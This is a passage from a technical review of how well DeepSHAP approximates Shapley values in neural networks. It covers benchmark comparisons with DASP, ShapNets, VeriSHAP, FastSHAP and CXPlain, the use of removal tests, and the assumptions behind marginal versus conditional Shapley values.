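| Recognising MNIST digits | LeNet-5, with two convolutional layers, max pooling and three fully connected layers | 784 | Sampling with 6 million evaluations, for 50 images |

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross did not test DeepSHAP separately because, with a single zero baseline, it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Rescale is a fair substitute on the first two networks. LeNet-5 has max pooling, for which Lundberg and Lee's recipe uses the Shapley values of the maximum, so the two methods agree there only if the DeepLIFT software treats the maximum in the same way. Elsewhere in their article, Ancona and colleagues describe DeepSHAP as a variant of RevealCancel instead. The experiment included both rules, so it is informative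 under either description.

The comparison used root mean squared error, which gives the typical size of the error in an attribution, and Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two methods rank the features. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The article plots both measures against the number of network evaluations but doesn't print the values in its main text, so it is easier to tell which method is better than by how much.

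On all three tasks, DASP approximated the Shapley values better than integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT. On the Parkinson's data, this was true even when DASP used only a few subset sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP converge to the exact values, so they can always become more accurate than DASP eventually, but they needed many more evaluations to do so. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross concluded that methods based on backpropagation are "fast but coarse" approximations of Shapley values.

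Shrikumar and colleagues got their best results on another version of this DNA task by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. This combination was also the most accurate of the backpropagation methods when measured against Shapley values. Most people now run DeepSHAP with Rescale throughout, which is somewhat less accurate for this network than the combination and saves little computation.

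On MNIST, the backpropagation methods produced maps that looked noisier than those from DASP and sampling. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross suspected that these methods are more sensitive to noisy local gradients. KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling on this task, which they attributed to KernelSHAP's assumption of linearity. That explanation is doubtful, because KernelSHAP's regression recovers the exact Shapley values of any model once it includes all subsets. With 784 features, sampling noise is a more likely cause.

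The MNIST reference values contain some noise. The article doesn't make clear whether the 6 million evaluations are for one image or for all 50. One random order takes 785 evaluations, so the figure corresponds to about 7,600 orders per image in the first case, but only about 150 in the second. Either way, the noise can't explain why DeepLIFT did worse than DASP, because it is independent of both methods and so on average adds the same amount to each one's mean squared error.

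A more important limitation is that the test uses only one baseline, a vector of zeros, which may be unusual. When DeepSHAP averages over a background set, its error can't be larger than the average of the errors for the individual baselines, but the test doesn't measure the errors for other baselines. DASP assumes a zero baseline, though Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey that it could be adapted to other baselines to estimate marginal Shapley values. They see DeepLIFT's larger error as a tradeoff for its flexibility.

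### Size of the error and order of the features

A method can do well on root mean squared error and badly on rank correlation, or the reverse. In the running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$ with two background points, DeepSHAP gives $(1.17, 0.33)$ instead of the exact $(1.25, 0.25)$. The root mean squared error is 0.08, but DeepSHAP ranks the features correctly, so the rank correlation is 1.

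Rank correlation can also be low when the errors are small, if a few features matter and the rest barely do. Suppose the exact values are $(10, 0.02, 0.01, 0)$ and a method returns $(10, 0, 0.01, 0.02)$. The total is right and no attribution is off by more than 0.02, but the rank correlation is only 0.2 because the second and fourth features have swapped places. In an image with 784 pixels, most of the ranking may concern pixels that hardly affect the output. A user who only wants to find the most important region can ignore a low rank correlation in this case, but comparing attributions between patients requires accurate sizes.

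Digit images also make the task easier than their pixel count suggests when the baseline is zero. A black pixel has value zero, which matches its baseline, so its Shapley value and DeepLIFT attribution are both exactly zero. The two attributions therefore always agree on black pixels, which lowers the average error and tends to raise the rank correlation.

### Error figures from Shapley Explanation Networks

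*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) reports DeepSHAP's error on an unusual kind of network. A Shapley Explanation Network, or ShapNet, consists of modules small enough, usually with two to four inputs each, to compute their own Shapley values by enumeration every time they run. A shallow ShapNet adds up the Shapley values from many modules, and because Shapley values are linear, the sums are the exact Shapley values of the whole network. A deep ShapNet feeds the attributions from one layer of modules into the next. Its attributions still add up to the correct total, but they are no longer exact Shapley values, because Shapley values have no chain rule.

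Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on three tabular data sets and explained them with their own built-in attributions, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They measured the error of an explanation $\gamma$ as

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i - \gamma_i|}{n \sum_i \phi_i},$$

which is the mean absolute error per feature as a fraction of the total change in output. For classifiers, they averaged this over the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

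| Data set and model | Features | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples | KernelSHAP, default samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, deep ShapNet | 8 | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Yeast, shallow ShapNet | 8 | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Synthetic, deep ShapNet | 16 | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Synthetic, shallow ShapNet | 16 | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Breast cancer, deep ShapNet | 30 | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.0041 |
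| Breast cancer, shallow ShapNet | 30 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.0019 |

On the Yeast data with a deep ShapNet, DeepSHAP's attributions were off by an average of 31 percent of the total change in output. The errors varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.89 for the two Yeast models, larger than the means. KernelSHAP was more accurate in every row, even with 77 samples. Its default of just over 2,000 samples covers all 256 subsets of the Yeast features, which explains its errors of zero.

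These poor results for DeepSHAP may be unreliable because the error measure divides by the total change in output, which can be negative or close to zero. For deep ShapNets with random weights, for example, KernelSHAP's average error rose from 1,420 with 77 samples to 213,000 with the default number, although more samples should make it more accurate. DeepSHAP's average error on the same networks was 0.00003, with a standard deviation of 5.23. This is impossible for 100 numbers that are all zero or positive, because their standard deviation can be at most ten times their mean. Either positive and negative values cancelled out in the average, or the table contains a mistake.

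The comparison with KernelSHAP is more reliable than the absolute figures because both methods were tested on the same models with the same measure. But the gap on the synthetic data is so large that propagation error may not be the only cause. The target in that data is the sum of the squared features plus their product and some noise. Since every feature lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the product is always smaller than 0.00002, so the target is practically a sum of functions of individual features. For a well-trained network and a zero baseline, each feature's Shapley value should be close to its square. Attributing zero to every feature would therefore produce an error of about $1/16$, or 0.06, while DeepSHAP's error was about 60 times larger.

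One possible explanation is a software problem. For each prediction, a ShapNet runs the same small module several times on different combinations of its inputs. A DeepSHAP implementation that stores only one activation per unit would mix up these runs. If that happened, the figures would be weak evidence of how DeepSHAP performs on ordinary networks, where each unit usually runs once per prediction.

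The reference values were least reliable for the breast cancer data. Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples as their reference for everything except Yeast. That is enough to cover every subset of 16 features, but the breast cancer data has 30 features, and the samples cover less than 0.01 percent of their subsets. They also did not report a rank correlation, so we don't know whether DeepSHAP at least put the features in the right order.

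Chen and colleagues cite this study and the DASP comparison to support their statement that DeepLIFT has a larger bias than DASP or ShapNets. The DASP comparison is stronger evidence because it tested all the methods on ordinary networks. A ShapNet's built-in attributions can't explain any other model, so a user with a trained network can't simply switch to them.

### VeriSHAP and the limits of exact computation

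The reference values have improved since these studies. Boetius and colleagues developed VeriSHAP, which can compute exact Shapley values without going through every subset. It uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs. Given a range for each input, bound propagation works layer by layer to find a range guaranteed to contain the output.

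For example, VeriSHAP can bound the Shapley value of $x_1$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. It starts without fixing whether $x_2$ is present and lets $x_2$ take any value between 0 and 1. With $x_1$ present, the output is between 1 and 2. With $x_1$ absent, the ReLU's argument is at most 0, so the output is 0. Therefore $x_1$ contributes between 1 and 2 whether or not $x_2$ is present, and its Shapley value is also between 1 and 2.

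VeriSHAP then splits the subsets into those without $x_2$ and those with it. The contribution of $x_1$ is exactly 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Each group has half the weight in the Shapley formula, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 1.5.

With more features, the algorithm keeps splitting groups of subsets in this way. If it has decided on the presence or absence of $s$ features, of which $r$ are present, the group's weight is

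$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Multiplying each group's bounds by its weight and adding the results gives bounds on the Shapley value. A group needs no further splitting once its lower and upper bounds are equal, however many subsets it contains. This happens at the first step for a linear model, and it can happen for a ReLU network as soon as the network is linear on all the inputs in a group. In the worst case, VeriSHAP still has to split until every group contains a single subset.

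Boetius and colleagues compared it with the enumeration algorithm in the SHAP software library, using 100 background points and ten test inputs per data set. The table gives median times. The last column gives the time taken for the bounds to be at most 10 percent of the network's output from their midpoint.

| Data set | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
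| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 25 s | 17 s |
| Default | 23 | out of memory | 133 s | 127 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 316 s | 81 s |
| Steel | 27 | out of memory | not reached | 37 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | not reached | 49 s |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | not reached | 269 s |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | not reached | 13 s |

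Enumeration is faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features, but beyond that it exhausts the graphics card's 48 gigabytes of memory. VeriSHAP reached exact values for up to 25 features, which have about 32 times as many subsets as 20 features. But the number of features is only a rough guide to difficulty. VeriSHAP found useful bounds for the 60 features of the Sonar data within seconds, but failed to find tight bounds for three other data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

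The networks in this table are small. The Mushroom network has a single hidden layer of 8 units, and the largest network has three layers of 64. In another experiment on the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues increased the hidden layer to 32,768 units and found that the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They note that these networks probably all learned similar functions. The running time depends more on the complexity of the function than on the number of units, and a large network trained on a harder task would usually learn a more complicated function.

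VeriSHAP also computed exact Shapley values for a convolutional network's output on an MNIST image, divided into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. The 64 patches have more than $10^{19}$ subsets, but the computation took only 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of them. The zero baseline probably helped, since replacing a black patch with zeros changes nothing.

Boetius and colleagues present VeriSHAP partly as a benchmark for approximate methods, and they name DeepSHAP as one, but their experiments do not include it. In the main text, they test KernelSHAP and two newer sampling methods: LeverageSHAP, which chooses its subsets by a different rule, and TreeMSR, which uses a fitted tree model to reduce sampling noise. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between data sets. The appendices add more data sets and a fourth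 sampling method, LinearMSR, which performed much like LeverageSHAP.

Testing DeepSHAP the same way would be straightforward. VeriSHAP uses the marginal value function with a fixed background set, so running DeepSHAP with the same 100 points would isolate the propagation error. Even where VeriSHAP gives only bounds, an attribution outside them is wrong by at least its distance from the nearest bound. But wide bounds would leave many errors undetected. In the running example, DeepSHAP's error is about 4 percent of the output, which could easily fall within bounds of 10 percent.

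### From small networks to large ones

Comparing DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values on a small network can show how large the propagation error is and which rule or architecture reduces it, but not how the error changes as networks grow. A deeper network has more places where errors can arise, but errors from successive layers can also offset each other, as in the earlier example with two nested ReLUs. A good or bad result on a network with two hidden layers therefore may not carry over to one with fifty.

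Grouping pixels into patches makes larger images manageable but changes which Shapley values are computed. DeepSHAP gives an attribution to each pixel, and one would add these up to get a figure for the patch. But the Shapley value of a patch that switches as a whole is generally not the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. In the earlier bank example, the decision tree adds 6 only if all three of an applicant's features have the right values, so each feature has a Shapley value of 2. If the first two features always switch together, they count as one participant. That pair and the third feature are both necessary, so each gets 3. The individual values of the first two features add up to 4, so a method that is perfectly accurate for single features would appear to have an error of 1 in a test on groups.

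For networks with thousands of separate inputs, sampling is still the practical way to get reference values, but the number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so 7,600 random orders would take about 380 million evaluations per image. One could instead check a random selection of pixels, since each sample of a pixel's contribution takes only two evaluations, with and without that pixel. Taking 10,000 samples for each of 100 pixels would require 2 million evaluations, about a third of the number that Ancona, Öztireli and Gross reported for MNIST. This would estimate the typical error per pixel, but not the accuracy of the whole map.

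## Indirect tests: removing features, human judgement and run time

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most networks that people want to explain, so much of the evidence on DeepSHAP comes from tests that don't need them. The most common is the removal test, or ablation test, which replaces the features that a method ranks highest and measures how the network's output changes. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly as more features are replaced.

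### How a removal test works

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* defines the test by an order for replacing the features, a replacement input $r$ and an output to measure. Take $M$ explained inputs $x_1, \dots, x_M$, and let $x_j^{(k)}$ be the $j$-th input after its $k$ highest-ranked features have taken their values from $r$. The test plots

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f\bigl(x_j^{(k)}\bigr)$$

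against $k$. Features with positive and negative attributions need separate runs. Removing the most positive features should make the output fall, and removing the most negative ones should make it rise. In a mixed run the two effects would partly cancel.

Because the test uses only the ranking, it can miss large errors in the attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(3,2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the exact Shapley values are $(1,1)$, while Rescale gives $(0,2)$. Rescale ranks the second feature first, and removing it takes the output from 2 to 0. No ranking could do better, so Rescale gets a perfect score even though it gives the first feature no credit.

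Exact Shapley values can also do badly on the test. Add a third feature to the saturated network from the discussion of DeepLIFT:

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.4\,x_3.$$

At $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 1.4 and the exact Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$. Removing $x_1$, one of the two top features, leaves the output at 1.4 because $x_2$ alone keeps the first part saturated. Removing $x_3$ instead would lower it to 1. If two features are removed, following the Shapley ranking removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lowers the output to 0.4, while starting with $x_3$ leaves it at 1, so which ranking scores better depends on how many features are removed.

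A good score therefore shows that the top-ranked features matter to the network, but not that their attributions are close to the Shapley values. The score also depends on the replacement values, which have a large effect in the published comparisons.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee ran a removal test on the digit classifier from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each image of an 8, they used a method's attributions to choose the 20 percent of pixels (about 157 of 784) whose removal should make the network classify the image as a 3. They measured the change in log-odds over 20 random images. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keep changing when $p$ is already close to 0 or 1.

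The test compared LIME, the original DeepLIFT, a new DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, and KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples, which was labelled "SHAP". The new DeepLIFT served as the fast, network-specific method. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods closer to the Shapley values did better.

This is weak evidence for DeepSHAP as people now use it, since none of the four methods tested combined Rescale with an average over background data. If anything, Rescale is closer to the original DeepLIFT than to the new version, which was meant to improve on it. Both versions of DeepLIFT also explained a normalised form of the scores that enter the softmax, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the model's output, so some of the difference in their results may not reflect how well they approximate Shapley values.

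### Removal tests of G-DeepSHAP

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* contains the most detailed removal tests by DeepSHAP's developers. Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared G-DeepSHAP, the version for chains of different models, with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

The table lists their designs. Boosted trees are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Most of the settings, including the sample sizes, come from the 2021 preprint, so some may differ in the 2022 journal version.

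| Task | Chain of models | Inputs explained | Baselines | Features removed | Samples per explanation for the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising zeros in MNIST | Convolutional network, then boosted trees | 20 draws of 5 images | 100 | Top 10 percent of pixels | 100,000 |
| Predicting repayment of home equity loans | Boosted trees and a small network, then boosted trees | 1,000 | 100 | Top 5 of 22 | 100, perhaps only for IME |
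| Explaining the loss of a mortality model | Boosted trees, then the loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | One after another | Not given |

On the digits, G-DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and LIME and did about as well as IME. It was also about ten times faster than the other methods, of which KernelSHAP was the fastest. KernelSHAP's poor result is odd because the method converges to the exact Shapley values. The preprint suggests that KernelSHAP's unusual maps may be due to the software's default regularization, which pushes small attributions towards zero. If so, the test shows that G-DeepSHAP beats KernelSHAP with its default settings, but it is weaker evidence about how the methods themselves compare.

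In the credit test, the fraud, credit and bank models from the earlier simulation used 3, 9 and 10 of the 22 features. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, the best methods in this test, and several orders of magnitude faster. It was clearly better than LIME and about ten times faster. But only the credit model was a neural network. The other 13 features reach the output through trees alone, for which G-DeepSHAP uses TreeSHAP, so the result depends heavily on a method that is exact for single tree models.

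The mortality test uses boosted trees, not a neural network, to predict deaths from US health survey data, and G-DeepSHAP divides the model's loss among the features. G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than the three other methods. It also did best of the four when the test removed features with negative loss attributions, which had been helping the model, and was close to the best for features with positive ones. Since TreeSHAP explains the trees exactly, the only approximation is the final step from prediction to loss. The test supports this step but provides no evidence about DeepLIFT's rules inside a network.

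Explaining a model's loss can help identify features that make its predictions worse. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee removed features with positive loss attributions, the mean loss fell. Attributions for the model's output could not identify these harmful features, since removing features with either positive or negative output attributions raised the loss. In another experiment, the researchers recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms for part of the test data. The loss attributions revealed the error for people who had died, because the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions. They did not reveal it for survivors, because a higher weight lowers the model's predicted risk of death and the error only made its correct predictions more confident.

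The speed ratios in these tests depend on the settings. A sampling method's run time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so KernelSHAP might have been about as fast as G-DeepSHAP on the digits with 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, but its typical sampling error would have been about three times larger. DeepSHAP's run time grows with the number of baselines, so a claim that it is ten or a hundred times faster means little without the number of samples and the number of baselines.

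Chen, Lundberg and Lee also ran removal tests on random trees and networks, and report that TreeSHAP and G-DeepSHAP did well there too. This is a useful check because a random model has learned nothing about the data, so an explanation that only highlighted plausible features would fail.

### CXPlain: learning to explain

A different way to save time is to train a second network that produces the explanations. Each new explanation then takes one forward pass. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, trained such a network on the results of removing one feature at a time. If $\varepsilon$ is the explained model's error with all features and $\varepsilon_{-i}$ its error without feature $i$, the target for that feature is

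$$\omega_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{-i} - \varepsilon}{\sum_j (\varepsilon_{-j} - \varepsilon)}.$$

These targets are not Shapley values, since they measure only the effect of removing a feature when all others are present. They would assign zero to both features of DeepLIFT's saturated network.

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers. One distinguished the digits 8 and 3 with 99.85 percent accuracy, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73 percent accuracy. For 100 test images from each task, they masked the pixels that a method ranked highest (10 percent of pixels for the digits and 30 percent for the photographs) and recorded how far the log-odds fell.

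On the digits, DeepSHAP did better than the other existing methods, including integrated gradients and plain gradients, and about as well as the best version of CXPlain. On the photographs, LIME was the strongest existing method, and CXPlain beat it by a statistically significant margin.

DeepSHAP's tie with CXPlain on the digits is more impressive than it looks, because the test favours CXPlain. CXPlain is trained to predict how masking a pixel affects the model's error, and the test measures how masking pixels affects the model's confidence. Schwab and Karlen also converted all attributions to absolute values to put them on one scale. If they ranked the pixels by these values, a pixel that DeepSHAP had correctly marked as evidence against the predicted class could rank as important. Masking it would raise the log-odds and lower DeepSHAP's score.

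DeepSHAP and CXPlain took similar amounts of time per explanation, and both were much faster than LIME and KernelSHAP. But CXPlain first has to compute its training targets, which takes $N(p+1)$ evaluations of the model for $N$ training examples with $p$ features. For 10,000 digit images with 784 separate pixels, that is 7.85 million evaluations before training of the second network begins. Unlike a single DeepSHAP run, CXPlain can also estimate the uncertainty of its explanations. Schwab and Karlen trained several explainers on random resamples of the data and used the spread of their outputs as the estimate. This spread correlated with the errors in the ranking, even with five explainers.

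### FastSHAP: paying for speed in advance

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer to output Shapley values. Training it on exact values would be far too expensive, so they used KernelSHAP's regression instead. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every input. FastSHAP trains one network $\phi(x, y; \theta)$, where $y$ is the class to explain and $\theta$ are the network's weights, to minimise the same squared error on average over many inputs, classes and subsets:

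$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The subsets $S$ follow KernelSHAP's weights. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible explainer returns the exact Shapley values if its attributions satisfy efficiency. A real explainer has limited data and capacity, so it only approximates them.

Adding an equal share of any missing total to every feature makes an estimate satisfy efficiency. If the total was wrong, this always moves the estimate closer to the Shapley values. The attributions with the right total form a flat surface that includes the Shapley values, and the correction moves the estimate to the nearest point on it. DeepSHAP's attributions already have the right total, so the correction doesn't change them.

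On four tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features, the fastest sampling method needed at least 200 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 on three of the data sets. These experiments did not include DeepSHAP, but a comparison on images did.

For the images, Jethani and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2016, and two data sets of everyday objects, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They divided each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and ranked them. In the exclusion test they removed the highest-ranked patches first, and in the inclusion test they started from an empty image and added those patches first. They recorded how often the prediction matched the original one as the share of patches removed or added rose from 0 to 100 percent, then measured the area under each curve. A good explanation has a small area for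 exclusion and a large one for inclusion.

The table shows results for 1,000 images. KernelSHAP replaced missing patches with zeros. KernelSHAP-S used a surrogate model, a second network trained to make predictions from incomplete images. GradCAM builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
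|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

DeepSHAP came seventh of eight in both exclusion tests. In the inclusion tests it came second on CIFAR-10 and shared fourth place on Imagenette. Its maps looked grainy and highlighted only small parts of the main object.

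DeepSHAP's exclusion scores are very close to KernelSHAP's in three of the four columns, so propagation error may not be the main reason they are poor. Replacing KernelSHAP's zeros with a surrogate model changes its scores by 0.05 to 0.10, much more than most of the gaps between KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. This suggests that how absent features were defined mattered more in this test than how the Shapley values were estimated. However, the two methods' scores are not strictly comparable. KernelSHAP's estimates were noisy, and it worked directly on patches, while Jethani and colleagues added up DeepSHAP's attributions for the pixels in each patch, which generally doesn't give the patch's own Shapley value.

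These rankings date from 2021 and may not carry over to transformers, the architecture of most large models today. None of the tests described so far used a transformer as the model to be explained.

### When training an explainer pays off

Jethani and colleagues also measured run times using a single Nvidia V100 graphics card and 8 processor cores. The table gives the minutes needed to explain 1,000 images, with any training time listed separately.

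| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Training, CIFAR-10 | Training, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 | 694 | 146 |
| CXPlain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 538 | 93 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 1.05 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 5.39 | 6.01 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP-S | 460 | 586 | 362 | 73 |

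DeepSHAP took about a third of a second per image. KernelSHAP, with the default settings of the SHAP library, took 84 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 181 times as long on Imagenette. Integrated gradients was about six times faster than DeepSHAP, although a single DeepLIFT pass takes less computation than integrating a gradient. This speed difference depends on how many baselines DeepSHAP averages over, which the paper doesn't report, and on how many points integrated gradients uses.

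Once trained, FastSHAP is more than a hundred times faster than DeepSHAP, but it has to explain many images to make up for its training time. On CIFAR-10, it saves 5.35 minutes per 1,000 images, so it needs about 130,000 images to make up for 694 minutes of training. On Imagenette, it needs about 25,000. The data sets contain only 60,000 and 13,394 images, so explaining every image in either one once would be faster with DeepSHAP. Compared with KernelSHAP, FastSHAP makes up for its training time after about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 130 on Imagenette.

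FastSHAP must be retrained when the explained model changes, whereas DeepSHAP works on a new model immediately. FastSHAP also needs training data, though on Imagenette it still outperformed most other methods with a quarter of the training images. In the image experiments, Jethani and colleagues did not enforce efficiency, so FastSHAP's attributions need not add up to the change in output, whereas DeepSHAP's do. But a service that must explain millions of predictions from one fixed model, each within milliseconds, would benefit from a trained explainer.

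*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) introduces SimSHAP, a simpler training method that minimises the squared distance between the explainer's output and sampled estimates of the Shapley values. The estimates can be rough, because a network trained on many unbiased but noisy targets tends to learn their average.

### Unnatural inputs and shared replacement values

Removal tests can create inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a photograph with a third of its pixels set to zero. If the network's confidence then drops sharply, the cause may be the strange image rather than the loss of important information. A method could therefore score well by finding the pixels whose removal disrupts the network most, even if they hold little important information.

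Some tests avoid this problem by design. Erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 leaves something close to a 3, which is an ordinary input for a digit classifier. It's much harder to remove part of a photograph and still have an ordinary image.

Jethani and colleagues dealt with the problem by training a separate evaluation model for their image tests. They showed it images with random sets of patches masked and trained it to reproduce the original network's prediction for the full image, so masked images are normal inputs for this model. Because one model handles all subsets, they also didn't need to train a new model on each set of remaining features, as an earlier remedy did.

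But the evaluation model is not the network that DeepSHAP explained. It can learn to recognise a dog from its background when the dog is masked, even if the original network hardly uses the background. The test then measures how much information a patch contains about the prediction, which is closer to what conditional Shapley values describe than to the marginal ones DeepSHAP estimates. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S used a surrogate model whose training differed from the evaluation model's only in how often each subset appeared. This similarity probably helped them, but it can't explain everything, because GradCAM used no surrogate and still came within 0.01 of FastSHAP in the exclusion test on Imagenette.

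A similar advantage arises whenever a method and a test use the same replacement values. In one experiment, Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained predictions for older men and replaced the removed features with the average values for older men. Attributions computed with a background of older men did better than those with a general background. This would be expected if the test measures how these men differ from other older men. It doesn't show that the general background is wrong, because attributions computed with that background compare the men with a broader group.

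One can also defend unnatural inputs as part of what DeepSHAP is meant to measure. Marginal Shapley values are averages over hybrids of the explained input and the baselines, and many of these hybrids are implausible. A removal test that uses the same hybrids checks the network's behaviour on the points that define these values. Anyone who considers those points irrelevant is objecting to marginal Shapley values themselves, and estimating them more accurately would not resolve the objection.

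For this defence to work fully, the test should use each baseline separately and average the outputs. The tests of G-DeepSHAP instead replaced features with a mean, although Chen, Lundberg and Lee had rejected a mean baseline for the attributions. Using a mean also gave the wrong total in the running example. On MNIST, the mean of 100 random digits is a grey blur that is neither a digit nor one of the baselines.

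Shared replacement values matter less when all the methods estimate the same Shapley values. The tests of G-DeepSHAP compared it with KernelSHAP and IME using the same background data for all three, at least on the digits and the loan applications, so the data gave none of them an advantage. These comparisons show the smallest differences in quality and the largest in speed, and they are fairer than those between DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, which define an absent feature differently.

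### Asking people to share the credit

Lundberg and Lee also compared explanations with human judgement. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide an outcome among its causes. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanation given by a person who understands the model.

Both tasks used earlier examples. In one, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people divided the five dollars that the three men won together. For each task, Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer with Shapley values and with the results of LIME or DeepLIFT. The Shapley values agreed with people's answers much better.

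The sickness task is not very demanding. The two symptoms play identical roles, so any rule that treats them equally and hands out the whole score gives 1 to each. People may have split the score in half without considering what each symptom does alone. The prize task is more informative, because its Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0 dollars require some reasoning about who could have won what. But it concerns fair pay, which is close to the problem Shapley invented his values to solve, and people might reason differently about pixels.

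Neither task tests DeepSHAP on a network. The prize is a single maximum, and DeepSHAP gives its Shapley values by construction because Lundberg and Lee's recipe computes them exactly. The study includes neither source of propagation error. It supports choosing Shapley values as a target for simple functions that people can understand.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses another kind of human check, comparing attributions with published research. In models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast tumour stage from gene activity, several of the highest-ranked genes already had known links to related diseases. One of them, SERPINA3, is overactive in prion diseases, which also destroy brain tissue. Such agreement tests the model and the explanation together, and a long list of genes will often contain some with a known link. The check may also not involve DeepLIFT's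 rules, because the main text calls the models neural networks but the preprint's appendix describes them as boosted trees explained with TreeSHAP.

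## What the background data assume, and what changing them does

DeepSHAP fills in absent features from the background data, regardless of the known features' values. This treats known and absent features as independent, but in most data they are related. Heavier people tend to have a higher body mass index, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Researchers disagree about whether this makes marginal Shapley values a poor target for explanations or the right one. Several experiments have also measured how the attributions change with the choice and number of background examples.

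### Two features that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare marginal and conditional Shapley values on a small example. Two features always have the same value, as if two sensors measured the same signal, with half of the data at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ ignores the second feature. The table shows both value functions for the explained input $(1,1)$, with the two data points as background.

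| Known features | Inputs, marginal | Value, marginal | Inputs, conditional | Value, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are $(0.5, 0)$. The conditional ones are $(0.25, 0.25)$, because if we know the second sensor reads 1, we also know the first does.

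The two versions can differ even when the correlation is imperfect. If each feature is 1 half the time and the features agree with probability $q$, the second feature's conditional Shapley value at $(1,1)$ is $(q - 0.5)/2$. This is 0 when the features are independent and 0.2 when they agree 90 percent of the time. The marginal value is 0 for every $q$.

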